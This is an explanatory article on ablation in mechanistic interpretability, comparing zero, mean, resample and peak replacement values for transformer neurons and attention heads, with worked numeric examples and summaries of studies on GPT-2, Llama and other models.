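# What It Means for a Part of a Neural Network to Be Inactive

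## Components of a transformer and the ways of switching them off

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it computes its output. One of its standard experiments is ablation. A researcher runs the network on an input, replaces the output of one part with a different value, lets the rest of the computation continue, and measures how much the final prediction changes. If it changes a lot, the part presumably mattered.

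An attention head carries information from one word to another in a language model. A researcher cannot switch it off by deleting its output, because the next step of the computation needs a vector of numbers in that place. The replacement could be all zeros, the head's average output over a large body of text, or its output on an unrelated sentence. Each choice implies a view of what the head's output is when it is doing nothing. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) prefer the word "intervention" to "ablation" because the procedure replaces one value with another and removes nothing from the network.

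The same problem arises for any component, that is, any part of a network whose output a researcher can read and replace. A component can be as small as a single neuron or as large as a whole layer.

### What the components compute

A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every token position it keeps a running vector, which may be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts out as an embedding that stands for the token, and each layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. A typical layer has an attention block followed by a block of neurons, and each block computes its result from the current stream and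 adds that result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore a plain sum, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out in this form:

stream after layer L = initial embedding + every component's output in layers 1 to L

After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

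Components contribute by addition, so a component that outputs zero leaves the running sum unchanged, which makes zero seem the obvious way to switch it off. However, a component can have a sizeable output without adding new information. Information in the stream stays there until something cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this by reading part of the stream and adding its negative, which leaves the stream with less information than before.

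**Neurons.** Neurons sit in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), also called the feedforward network, which processes each token position separately. A neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, sums the products, adds a learned constant called the bias, and passes the total through a nonlinear function. With the sum written as a dot product, this is y = f(w·x + b) in the notation of *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019). A common choice of f is the rectifier, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2 uses a smooth variant called GELU. The result y is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has a fixed vector, which *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) calls its output vector. The MLP multiplies each neuron's output vector by its activation and adds the sum of the results to the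 stream.

A bias can keep a neuron active even when its weighted inputs sum to zero. For example, a neuron with inputs 2 and −1 and weights 0.5 and 1 has a weighted sum of zero. With a bias of 0.3, its activation under ReLU is 0.3, so it still adds 0.3 times its output vector to the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues note that Llama, PaLM and OLMo have no bias terms.

**Attention heads.** A head works across positions. For the token it is currently processing, it scores each token up to and including that one, and softmax converts the scores into attention weights, which are never negative and always sum to one. The rest takes three steps in the account by Elhage and colleagues:

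1. A matrix turns the residual stream at each position into a value vector.
2. The head averages the value vectors, using the attention weights.
3. A second matrix turns that average into the head's output, which goes into the stream at the current position.

If an attention head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its output is 0.7 times the first token's value vector, plus 0.2 times the second's and 0.1 times the third's. The weights always sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. Its output can be small only if the value vectors it combines are small or cancel out. Many heads put most of their weight on one uninformative token, usually the first, which is called an attention sink.

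Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and Elhage and colleagues treat them as independent contributors to the stream. However, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* that the layer sums its heads' outputs before they reach the stream, so two heads with large outputs can cancel each other. They therefore measure each head's output before the second matrix, where the heads are still separate. Zeroing a head's output has the same effect before or after this matrix, because the matrix maps a zero vector to a zero vector.

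**Normalisation.** Modern transformers rescale each block's input from the stream. LayerNorm subtracts the average entry of the vector from every entry, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned gain and bias. Zhang and Sennrich proposed RMSNorm as a substitute that needs less computation, and Llama 2 uses it. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries before applying the gain. Before the gain and bias are applied, the two methods give the same result exactly when the average is zero.

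Because of this rescaling, how much a component matters to the next block depends on everything else in the stream. Suppose the stream has only two entries, 3 and 4. Their root mean square is about 3.54, so RMSNorm (with a gain of one) gives 0.85 and 1.13. Setting to zero a component that contributed all of the 4 leaves 3 and 0. The root mean square falls to 2.12, and the first entry comes out as 1.41. The next block receives that entry two-thirds larger than before, even though its value in the stream is still 3.

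**Learned features.** Designers build neurons and heads into a model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model that researchers train afterwards to rebuild a network's activations as a bias plus a sparse sum of learned directions. "Sparse" means that only a few directions have a nonzero coefficient on any one input. Each direction, together with its coefficient on a given input, is an SAE feature, and researchers ablate features much as they ablate neurons.

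### Three replacement values, and what researchers infer from them

Three kinds of ablation are in common use:

- Zero ablation replaces the component's value with zero.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average value over a reference dataset.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the component's value on another, randomly drawn input.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) write A(x) for the value of component A on input x. The three replacements for A(x) are then 0, the expectation of A(X′), and A(X′) itself, where X′ is an input drawn independently of x. None of them depends on x. Li and Janson add a fourth option, optimal ablation, which replaces A(x) with the constant that minimizes the ablated model's expected loss.

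The replacement value is only one of the decisions in such an experiment. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, count six. The others are:

- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to replace a component's output everywhere or only along particular connections;
- which token positions to change;
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one;
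- whether to change the components under study or all the rest.

They compared seven well-known studies on these six points and found no two alike.

The simplest conclusion researchers draw from ablation results is how important a component is. Li and Janson define importance as the increase in the model's loss on a chosen task when the component is ablated. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the practice of testing the importance of heads by ablation to a 2019 study by Michel and colleagues, who zeroed the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little. Kadem and Zheng also explain that testing heads one at a time can underestimate their importance. If two heads do the same work, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both look unimportant, even though removing both would significantly harm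 performance.

If a model stops producing toxic text when certain heads are switched off, a researcher may infer that the behaviour depended on those heads, or make the stronger claim that the model has lost the ability to produce such text. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) ablates components to find which ones a task needs, then keeps those as a smaller model.

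### Circuits and the indirect object task

A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that is said to be sufficient for a particular task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines what a circuit computes as the model's output when every component outside the circuit is ablated, or switched off. Calling a circuit sufficient therefore means that it can perform the task while everything else is set to some chosen replacement value.

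Their paper also introduced a test case that much later work on ablation relies on, indirect object identification (IOI). The model sees an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and has to predict the next word, "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and ran them through GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name higher 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of SAE features, chose IOI partly because the answer is a single token and success is easy to score.

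The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads and follows a procedure that a person could write down. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others, acting at the end of the sentence, use that signal to steer attention away from "John". A last group, the Name Mover Heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it into the output.

To test the circuit, they used mean ablation on all the other heads, taking the averages from a dataset with the same templates but three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues give this example: "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". No name repeats, so no answer is correct. Averaging over such sentences keeps what they have in common, such as the grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but loses which names appear and which one is the duplicate. With every head outside the circuit held at these averages, the model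 kept 87% of its logit difference.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues switched off all the Name Mover Heads together, expecting the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally contribute little to the answer, had taken over the copying. Wang and colleagues called these Backup Name Mover Heads and guessed that they arise from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but did not establish the cause. Because other parts can compensate in this way, a small effect from an ablation doesn't show that the ablated part normally contributes little.

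### Three questions inside the word "inactive"

When researchers call a component inactive, they may mean that its output is small, that its output is at its usual level, or that it makes no difference to the result. On the same input, a component can be inactive in one of these senses but not another.

The size of an output is the length of a vector, which one can measure during an ordinary run of the model, but whether that length is small depends on what it is compared with. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that in Llama-3.2-3B, an average value-vector length of 1.0 may be the largest of any head in the first layer and the smallest in the last. For several of their measures, they therefore also divide a head's score by the average for its layer.

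An output's usual level is judged against the same component's other outputs. A head that adds nearly the same large vector to the residual stream on every sentence is always at its usual level, even though its output is never small, and that output does little to distinguish one sentence from another. The usual level also depends on the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) identifies a head in Llama 2 7B that is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia articles, so its average output on one collection would be a poor guide to its output on the other.

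A single run cannot show whether a component makes a difference. The Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 Small have large outputs that carry the answer, yet the model does almost as well without them. Wang and colleagues suspect that later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of built-in bias. If so, removing a head whose output never varies could still do harm.

Measures of inactivity disagree about which attention heads are inactive, some more than others. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues applied 12 measures, based on attention weights, value vectors or outputs, to the heads of Llama-3.1-8B. They set each threshold so that about a tenth of the heads counted as inactive. Even for the two measures that agreed most, only 58% of the heads that either one counted as inactive were counted as inactive by both.

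Whether a head makes a difference depends on what replaces its output, because measuring the difference means comparing a normal run with one in which that output has been replaced. The researcher may replace it with zero, the head's average output, or its output on another sentence. If a head's output is large and never changes, mean ablation replaces it with the same vector and has no effect. Zero ablation removes that large vector from the residual stream and may change the prediction a great deal.

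## Is zero a fact about the network or a convention?

If an attention head always produces the same large output, mean ablation has no effect, but zero ablation can have a large one. Zero ablation is the better test only if zero has a special role in the network's computation. For many components, which output counts as zero depends on which of many equivalent sets of weights is used.

### Moving zero without changing the function

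Take a component whose output is a single number h, and suppose the next step of the network multiplies it by a weight and adds a bias:

y = 3h + 1

Now raise the component's output by 5, so that h′ = h + 5, and lower the next bias by 15 to make up for it:

y = 3h′ − 14

The two versions compute the same function, so the network's normal behaviour is no reason to prefer one over the other. But setting the component to zero gives 1 in the first version and −14 in the second. Suppose also that h averages 2 over the reference dataset, so h′ averages 7.

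| What happens to the component | h | y = 3h + 1 | h′ | y = 3h′ − 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run on one input | 4 | 13 | 9 | 13 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | 1 | 0 | −14 |
| Mean ablation | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Mean ablation gives the same result in both versions because the mean shifts along with h. The replacement values in resample and optimal ablation shift too. Of these methods, only zero ablation gives different results, because zero stays fixed when h shifts.

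With vectors, the next step computes Wh + b. Replacing h by h + c and b by b − Wc changes no output, but it changes the result of zero ablation from b to b − Wc. Since c can be anything, one could rewrite the network in the example so that zero ablation gives any answer. Rescaling doesn't cause this problem, because doubling h and halving its weight keeps zero at zero.

This manoeuvre is standard. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), a paper on the computational complexity of training, uses it in a proof to remove biases. The proof sets the bias b of a middle neuron to zero and adds z·b to the bias of each neuron it feeds, where z is the connecting weight. This step works only because the middle neuron has no nonlinearity. Researchers have also applied such a shift to a network's inputs to test feature attribution methods.

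In their work on indirect object identification, Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value and found that zero ablation gave noisy results. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's example of a head that consistently adds 100 to the residual stream. Such a head works as a bias, so zeroing it could badly damage the model even though its output carries no information about the input. The paper reports a similar case in the first layer of its own transformer. Mean ablation, with averages from 1,000 samples, raised the mean squared error only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and the weights of one head there wrote in essentially a single direction, much like a bias.

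### Which parts of a network fix an origin

The shift argument holds only if the rest of the network uses h linearly, meaning it only multiplies h by weights and adds. Several common parts of a network break this condition.

Suppose h passes through a ReLU before anything else uses it. The ReLU turns values of −2 and 1 into 0 and 1. If h is shifted by 5, those values become 3 and 6 and pass through unchanged, so the outputs rise by 3 and 5. No single change to the next layer's bias can cancel both increases. The ReLU's kink therefore fixes where zero lies for its total input, including the bias.

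The rectifier's output has a natural resting value too, because every negative input produces the same number. If one added 5 to that output and corrected the next layer, the flat stretch would move from 0 to 5, but a researcher could still find it. Other activation functions have no such stretch at zero. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained versions of a GPT-2-sized model with sigmoid and softplus neurons, whose outputs are always above zero. When he wrote a new association into one of these neurons, it took effect everywhere because the neuron's output was never zero.

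Many current models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers computed from the same input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) writes this product as σ(u) times v, where σ(u) is the gate. When the gate is zero, the product is zero whatever v is. Adding 5 to the gate would add 5v to the product, and no constant bias could cancel that change because v varies with the input.

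RMSNorm doesn't subtract the average or add a bias, so shifting its input changes its output. It turns the stream (3, 4) into about (0.85, 1.13). Adding 5 to both entries gives (8, 9), which it turns into about (0.94, 1.06).

LayerNorm subtracts the average, and turns both (3, 4) and (8, 9) into (−1, 1). Adding the same number to every entry of the stream therefore has no effect in a LayerNorm model. TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability experiments, can remove this unused part from all weights that write to the stream. Its documentation page *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* recommends this centring step for measuring the stream's length, saying that it gives the stream "a meaningful zero". Centring can change the length a great deal. For example, (3, 4) has length 5, but after centring it is (−0.5, 0.5), with length 0.71. A head's output could thus count as large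 or small depending on how the researcher loaded the model.

RMSNorm fixes the origin of the whole stream, but not how the total is divided among the components. If one component writes 5 more on every input and another writes 5 less, the sum is the same. So the zero of either component is still a convention, even though the zero of the sum is a fact about the network.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the zero point of the logits is also a convention.

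Nonlinearities also complicate mean ablation. Suppose the total entering a rectifier is −1 on half of the inputs and 3 on the other half. Its mean is 1, so mean ablation just before the rectifier passes ReLU(1) = 1 to the next layer. The rectifier's outputs are 0 and 3, so mean ablation just after it passes on their mean, 1.5. The result of mean ablation can therefore depend on where the intervention is made, even though it doesn't depend on where zero is set. Researchers who report a mean ablation need to state where they took the mean.

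### A constant that belongs to no head in particular

The shift argument applies to attention heads in real models. In models such as GPT-2, each head adds a learned bias to every value vector before averaging them. For example, a head might give three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If their values, simplified to single numbers, are 2, 1 and −4 without the bias, the weighted average is 1.2. A value bias of 10 changes the values to 12, 11 and 6, and the average to 11.2. Because the weights sum to one, adding the bias always shifts the average by exactly the bias, whatever the head attends to.

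The head's second matrix then carries this constant into the output of the attention layer, which usually has a bias of its own. Nothing in the network's behaviour depends on which of the two holds the constant. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, the reference page for the library's older model class, puts it bluntly: the value bias "has nothing to do with the head". The library therefore offers to move it, a step called folding, with the formula given in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*:

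new output bias = old output bias + the sum over heads of (value bias × output matrix)

Folding leaves the model's predictions exactly the same but changes the effect of zero ablation. If the second matrix passes the number on unchanged, zeroing the head before folding removes 11.2 from the stream. Zeroing it after folding removes 1.2, because the other 10 is now in the layer's output bias. Mean ablation gives the same result either way, provided the researcher computes the average in the same version of the model that is being ablated.

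This is easy to miss because the library's defaults have changed. The older loading function folds value biases unless the user turns the option off. Version 3.0, announced in April (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*), introduced a new way of loading models that keeps the original weights. Users now have to ask for the old processing, and the TransformerLens migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour. A script that zeroes one head of GPT-2 can therefore measure different things under the old and new loading functions, even though it raises no error and the intact model's predictions are identical.

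There is a good argument for folding, since we learn nothing about what a head does from a number that is the same for every input and attention pattern. But folding removes only the constant stored as a bias. A head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token, on every input, writes nearly the same vector each time even if it has no value bias. Llama models have no bias terms to fold, but zeroing such a head in one of them still removes a nearly constant vector that later layers may rely on.

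### Removing one component rescales the others

Even when everyone agrees on which value counts as zero, setting a component to it affects more than that component. In the earlier example of the stream (3, 4), zeroing the 4 raised the normalised first entry from 0.85 to 1.41, so the next block received it 1.67 times as large as before. In a longer vector, zeroing one entry scales up all the others by the same factor, because RMSNorm divides every entry by the same number.

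The size of the effect depends on how much of the stream the component supplied. If it had written 40 instead of 4, removing it would have raised the normalised first entry from 0.11 to 1.41, about a thirteenfold increase. Removing a component can also shrink the normalised first entry. Suppose the other components write 5 into the second entry and one component writes −4, so the stream is (3, 1). Removing the −4 leaves (3, 5), and the normalised first entry falls from 1.34 to 0.73.

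Other replacement values also have this side effect, though it is often weaker. Replacing the 4 in (3, 4) with an average of 2 gives a first entry of 1.18, which is between the original 0.85 and the 1.41 from zero ablation.

Rescaling by normalisation can distort the measured effect of an ablation. The model's last normalisation feeds the matrix that produces the logits. If an ablation causes that normalisation to make everything that remains 1.67 times as large, a remaining logit difference of 3 becomes 5, although no component has added evidence for the right answer. Some of the apparent compensation by other components may therefore be due to rescaling.

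Later blocks compute their outputs from the altered stream. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a bound on how much ablating a head can change the output of the MLP in the same layer, and notes that the change is not zero in general. So the measured effect of an ablation combines the loss of the head's own contribution, the rescaling of the other components' contributions, and the resulting changes in the outputs of later components. Li and Subramani use relevance patching for gradient-based estimates, which treats the number that RMSNorm divides by as a constant. This keeps the rescaling out of the estimate, but an actual ablation includes it unless the researcher holds that number fixed.

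### The case for zero

Researchers use zero ablation for reasons beyond convenience. Kadem and Zheng defend it as a clear test of whether an attention head is necessary, because it removes the head's entire contribution.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, make the fullest case. They study which attention heads become active when a model learns to reason through mathematics problems, and they split what a head writes on a given input into two parts:

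output = average over prompts + deviation on this input

Zero ablation removes both a head's average output and its deviation from that average, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Testing how the model behaves without these heads altogether requires removing the average too.

They also argue that a suitable average can be hard to obtain. The indirect object task uses fixed sentence templates, so one can average over sentences that differ only in the names. Solutions to mathematics problems vary in length and content, so position 500 may be mid-calculation in one and at the final answer in another. In a pilot on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Park and colleagues mean-ablated five heads linked to reasoning and, separately, five heads from the circuit of the original model. Each ablation reduced the score on a set of competition problems from about 60 to about 50, so the test barely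 distinguished the two groups.

Zero ablation separated groups of heads more sharply, but its results are hard to interpret. In the same model, zeroing heads identified on a trivia task reduced the scores on all four benchmarks to 0. That would happen if those heads carried information that every task needs, if they supplied a constant that later layers need, or if removing them upset the normalisation. In the 7-billion-parameter version, zeroing the trivia heads raised the score on one competition from 40 to 50. Park and colleagues therefore treat a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads, as tested by removing them completely. They do not present zero as the only correct choice.

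Another argument is that zero ablation corresponds exactly to pruning, in which engineers delete parts of a network to make it smaller. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* shows that editing a component's output matrix and replacing its output during the run produce the same values everywhere in the network. Setting the output to zero therefore predicts precisely how the model would behave if the component were deleted and nothing else changed.

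A neuron can be pruned after being fixed at any constant, not just zero. If its value is fixed at k, it adds w·k to each neuron it feeds, where w is the connecting weight. An engineer can delete the neuron and add w·k to those neurons' biases. The resulting network is as small as it would be with zero ablation, and it behaves exactly as the ablated one did. Mean ablation therefore also corresponds to pruning, as long as the next layer has biases to adjust. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, where the goal was a smaller model, zero ablation was too aggressive because the extracted model had to keep more components to maintain its performance than it did with mean ablation.

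Evidence from networks other than transformers is mixed. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that, in convolutional networks trained to classify small images, setting activations to zero was significantly less damaging than setting them to their mean. This may be because such networks usually use the rectifier, which makes each unit output zero often. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (2018), Amjad, Liu and Geiger used zero as their standard for fully connected networks, but found the networks slightly more robust to the mean in a few cases.

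Some researchers who use zero make exceptions. When Li and Janson zero a component, they leave its output at the first position unchanged. All their sequences begin with the same padding token, so the output there is constant and cannot carry information about the input. The objection to zero rests on the same reasoning.

### How much the choice changes in practice

Recent papers state the objection as common knowledge. Li and Subramani write that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that units specialised for a task rarely rest at zero. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) uses mean ablation as the more conservative estimate of a component's importance because it preserves the component's typical activation.

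The choice between zero and the mean matters more when a component's average activation is further from zero, and that distance differs between models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested the choice on grammar. For each grammatical phenomenon, it identified the 1% of units most responsive to it, replaced their activations with zero and then with a mean, and measured how much worse each model became at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, the losses under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. Average activations in these models were around 0.0001 or smaller, so the two methods inserted almost the same number. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and lowest, at 0.541, for GPT-2, whose average activations are often well away from zero.

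This is awkward for the field because researchers worked out the indirect object circuit, and many of the methods that followed, in GPT-2. Even if zero and mean ablation agree in a Llama model, an older result on GPT-2 might not hold under both.

Li and Subramani also found close agreement in newer models. They ablated whole circuits in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and compared the losses in accuracy across six tasks. For circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, the losses from zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 in their main setting. For circuits made of single neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they found the circuit. A high correlation means both methods rank the losses in much the same order, but the losses could still differ in size.

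*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) set weights of a small Gemma model to zero, then repeated the test using the average weight of the whole matrix instead. The results were very close because that average is tiny compared with the weights it replaced. The same need not hold when replacing activations, because a component's average activation also depends on its inputs and biases, and can be far from zero even when its average weight is close to zero.

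The choice between zero and the mean can change which components a study identifies. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which take over when the main heads for the indirect object task are missing. It scored each method by how reliably it ranked backup heads above the rest, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Ablating heads one at a time scored 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampled values and 0.753 with the mean. For this task, ablating heads in combination improved the ranking more than any change of replacement value did, scoring between 0.941 and 0.974 with every value used.

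## Rest as a value the component ordinarily takes

Because zero is often a convention, many researchers instead treat a typical value of the component on real text as its resting state. One argument for the mean, given in *Circuit Breaking* (2023), is that it would be the best general estimate of the true value if a later component did not receive that value.

The best guess depends on how one measures error. The mean has the smallest average squared error, and the median has the smallest average absolute error. The most common value, or peak, is exactly right most often. Resample ablation uses a random draw from values the component has produced, which isn't meant to be a good guess.

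### One neuron and four typical values

If a component's values form a symmetrical bell curve, the mean, median and peak coincide. For a neuron that is silent on most tokens, the mean differs from the other two. If a neuron's activation is 0 on 99% of tokens and 50 on the other 1%, its median and peak are 0, but its mean is 0.5, a value the neuron never takes.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Average absolute change | Average squared change |
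|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.99 | 24.75 |
| Median | 0 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Peak | 0 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Random draw | 0 on 99% of draws, 50 on 1% | 0.99 | 49.5 |

If a neuron's mean activation is 0.5, replacing its activation with the mean may give it a value it never normally has. That may be harmless, since a later neuron that responds only to inputs above 10 gives the same output for 0.5 as for 0. Using the mean also has the advantage of preserving the neuron's average contribution to the residual stream, whereas using 0 lowers it.

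The difference grows when a researcher ablates many neurons at once. In a group of 1,000 such neurons that fire independently, about ten are at 50 on a typical token, so their activations add up to about 500. Mean ablation keeps that total but spreads it evenly over all 1,000 output vectors. Peak ablation sets each neuron to its most common value, 0, but all 1,000 would naturally be at 0 together on only about one token in 23,000.

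Replacing this neuron's value with a random draw leaves it unchanged on 98% of tokens. On almost 1%, it inserts 50 where the true value is 0, so later layers receive a strong signal for something that isn't in the text. For any component, the average squared change is twice that of mean ablation, because the drawn value varies as much as the true one. If the average of n independent draws replaces the value, the average squared change is the component's variance times (1 + 1/n), so resample ablation is the same as mean ablation with a reference dataset of one example.

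There is still a case for random draws, because a fixed value turns the component into a constant bias and so removes variation that later layers may need. A constant can also shift every output in the same direction. For example, if inserting the mean raises a model's numerical predictions, the ablation will seem to help when the original predictions were too low and hurt when they were too high.

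The median and the peak agree in this example, but they can differ. If a neuron's value is −3 on 40% of tokens, 1 on 30% and 2 on 30%, its peak is −3, its median is 1 and its mean is −0.3. None of these is obviously the value at which the neuron is doing nothing.

### Testing the peak

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) made an early comparison of these values in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. They suppose that a neuron has a default activation when the input contains nothing it responds to. Replacing its activation with a constant then removes information and adds noise that grows with the distance between the constant and the default. The information loss is the same for every constant, so the constant nearest the default should do the least damage.

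They studied the individual numbers in each attention head's output before its second matrix. To find the peak of a number's distribution, they sorted its values into narrow bins and took the midpoint of the fullest bin. They then replaced randomly chosen numbers, 10% more at each step, until they had replaced them all. They repeated this with three random seeds. The models were OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B, which predict the next token; RoBERTa Large, which fills in missing tokens; and ViT, which classifies images. For resampling, they used the activations produced by random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text in the language models, and by random pixels in ViT.

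The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent. For resampling, it shows whichever source did best.

| Share replaced | Replacement | OPT | Mistral | ViT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.1 | 60.1 | 80.3 | 73.0 |
| 50% | Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 52.6 |
| 50% | Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 51.1 |
| 50% | Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| 50% | Resampling | 29.9 | 27.0 | 39.3 | 24.8 |
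| 90% | Peak | 12.8 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| 90% | Mean | 12.6 | 10.8 | 0.2 | 10.5 |
| 90% | Zero | 11.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| 90% | Resampling | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.4 | 7.6 |

Replacing numbers with their peak value worked best in the two next-token models, though by only one or two points over the mean. Pochinkov and colleagues explain that the gaps are small because most of the numbers vary roughly symmetrically around zero, which makes zero, the mean and the peak nearly equal. Only a minority have two peaks or a peak away from zero. In ViT, results did not differ significantly among the three constants, and the choice of which numbers to replace mattered much more.

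In RoBERTa, the peak ranked first at 50% ablation but not at 90%. At 90%, the later layers were receiving almost none of their normal input, so the ranking there is weak evidence about a single neuron's resting value.

Resampling did poorly partly because it makes a larger change on average. Unnatural inputs such as random characters may also have contributed, but they can't be the whole explanation, because machine-generated text did worse than random characters in Mistral. The study also assumes that the best resting value is the one that does the least damage, which Li and Janson made into a definition with optimal ablation.

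Later comparisons have mostly left out the peak, and in some the choice between zero and the mean hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) switched off the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B most important for a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points with zero and 36.3 with the mean. That difference is smaller than the variation between random subsets of the data.

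In other cases, the choice of replacement value changes the size of the effect but not the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that contributed most to each of several domains. For language tasks, accuracy fell by 6.2 points when the neurons were set to their mean values, 8.5 when they were set to zero and 19.6 when they were given values from a counterfactual input. Under all three methods, each domain depended more on its own neurons than on those of other domains.

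Mean ablation sometimes gives more variable results than zero ablation. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found this in reward models, which score answers for training other models, and therefore used zero ablation throughout.

Random draws can themselves affect the result. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits did slightly better on the band of inputs they came from than on other bands, but only under resample ablation. The paper attributes this advantage to the resampled activations, and it was not significant in any model under mean ablation.

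### Typical on which text?

A component's typical value depends on the text used to measure it. Suppose a head outputs 10 when the next word should be a name and 0 otherwise, and that names come next at 2% of positions in ordinary text. Its mean is 0.2 over ordinary text, but 10 at the end of sentences from the indirect object task, where a name always comes next. Ablating the head on that task by setting its output to 0.2 removes nearly all of its signal, while setting it to 10 changes nothing.

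Miller and colleagues state the general rule that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the reference dataset and preserve whatever is constant in it. They consider this an advantage because it isolates the task from shared machinery such as grammar processing.

The drawback is that the ablation does not detect this shared machinery, even though the model cannot do the task without it. Miller and colleagues show this in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a specified program, so the right answer is known. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys the information and the program fails.

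An earlier study tested three automatic circuit finders, all of which relied on resampling, against the correct circuit under zero ablation, and none fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and tested all three against the correct circuit under resample ablation, which all three recovered perfectly.

Replacing components with their average outputs can preserve much of what they do. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* tested GPT-2 Small on predicting the third letter of acronyms, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO)". The method could replace 142 of the 144 attention heads with their average outputs over such prompts, and the model still got every test case right. An earlier manual analysis had identified eight heads as the circuit for this task, but the reduced models kept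 only a fifth of them on average. The paper suggests that a head's average output can replace a head that other kinds of ablation identify as important.

This makes some negative results hard to interpret. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a LessWrong post, describes an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing one head in the same layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, but replacing the head with its mean raised it by 7%. The post concludes that the apparent link between the head and the feature disappears. However, the mean came from 2,000 test sequences that all contained a repetition. If the head writes the same signal whenever a word repeats, that mean contains the signal, and mean ablation would leave the feature active even if the head drives it. Using a mean from text without repetitions would distinguish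 the two explanations.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean on the wrong text can also do damage that zeroing it does not. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons specific to one language. For the English neurons, the average activation on English text was within about half a standard deviation of zero, and zeroing them did no detectable harm to English. Replacing their activations with their average on other languages, about 1.5 standard deviations away, did harm English. Zero is a typical value for these neurons on English text, unlike their average on other languages. The harm might come from losing information about English or from inserting a value that normally accompanies another language, and this experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

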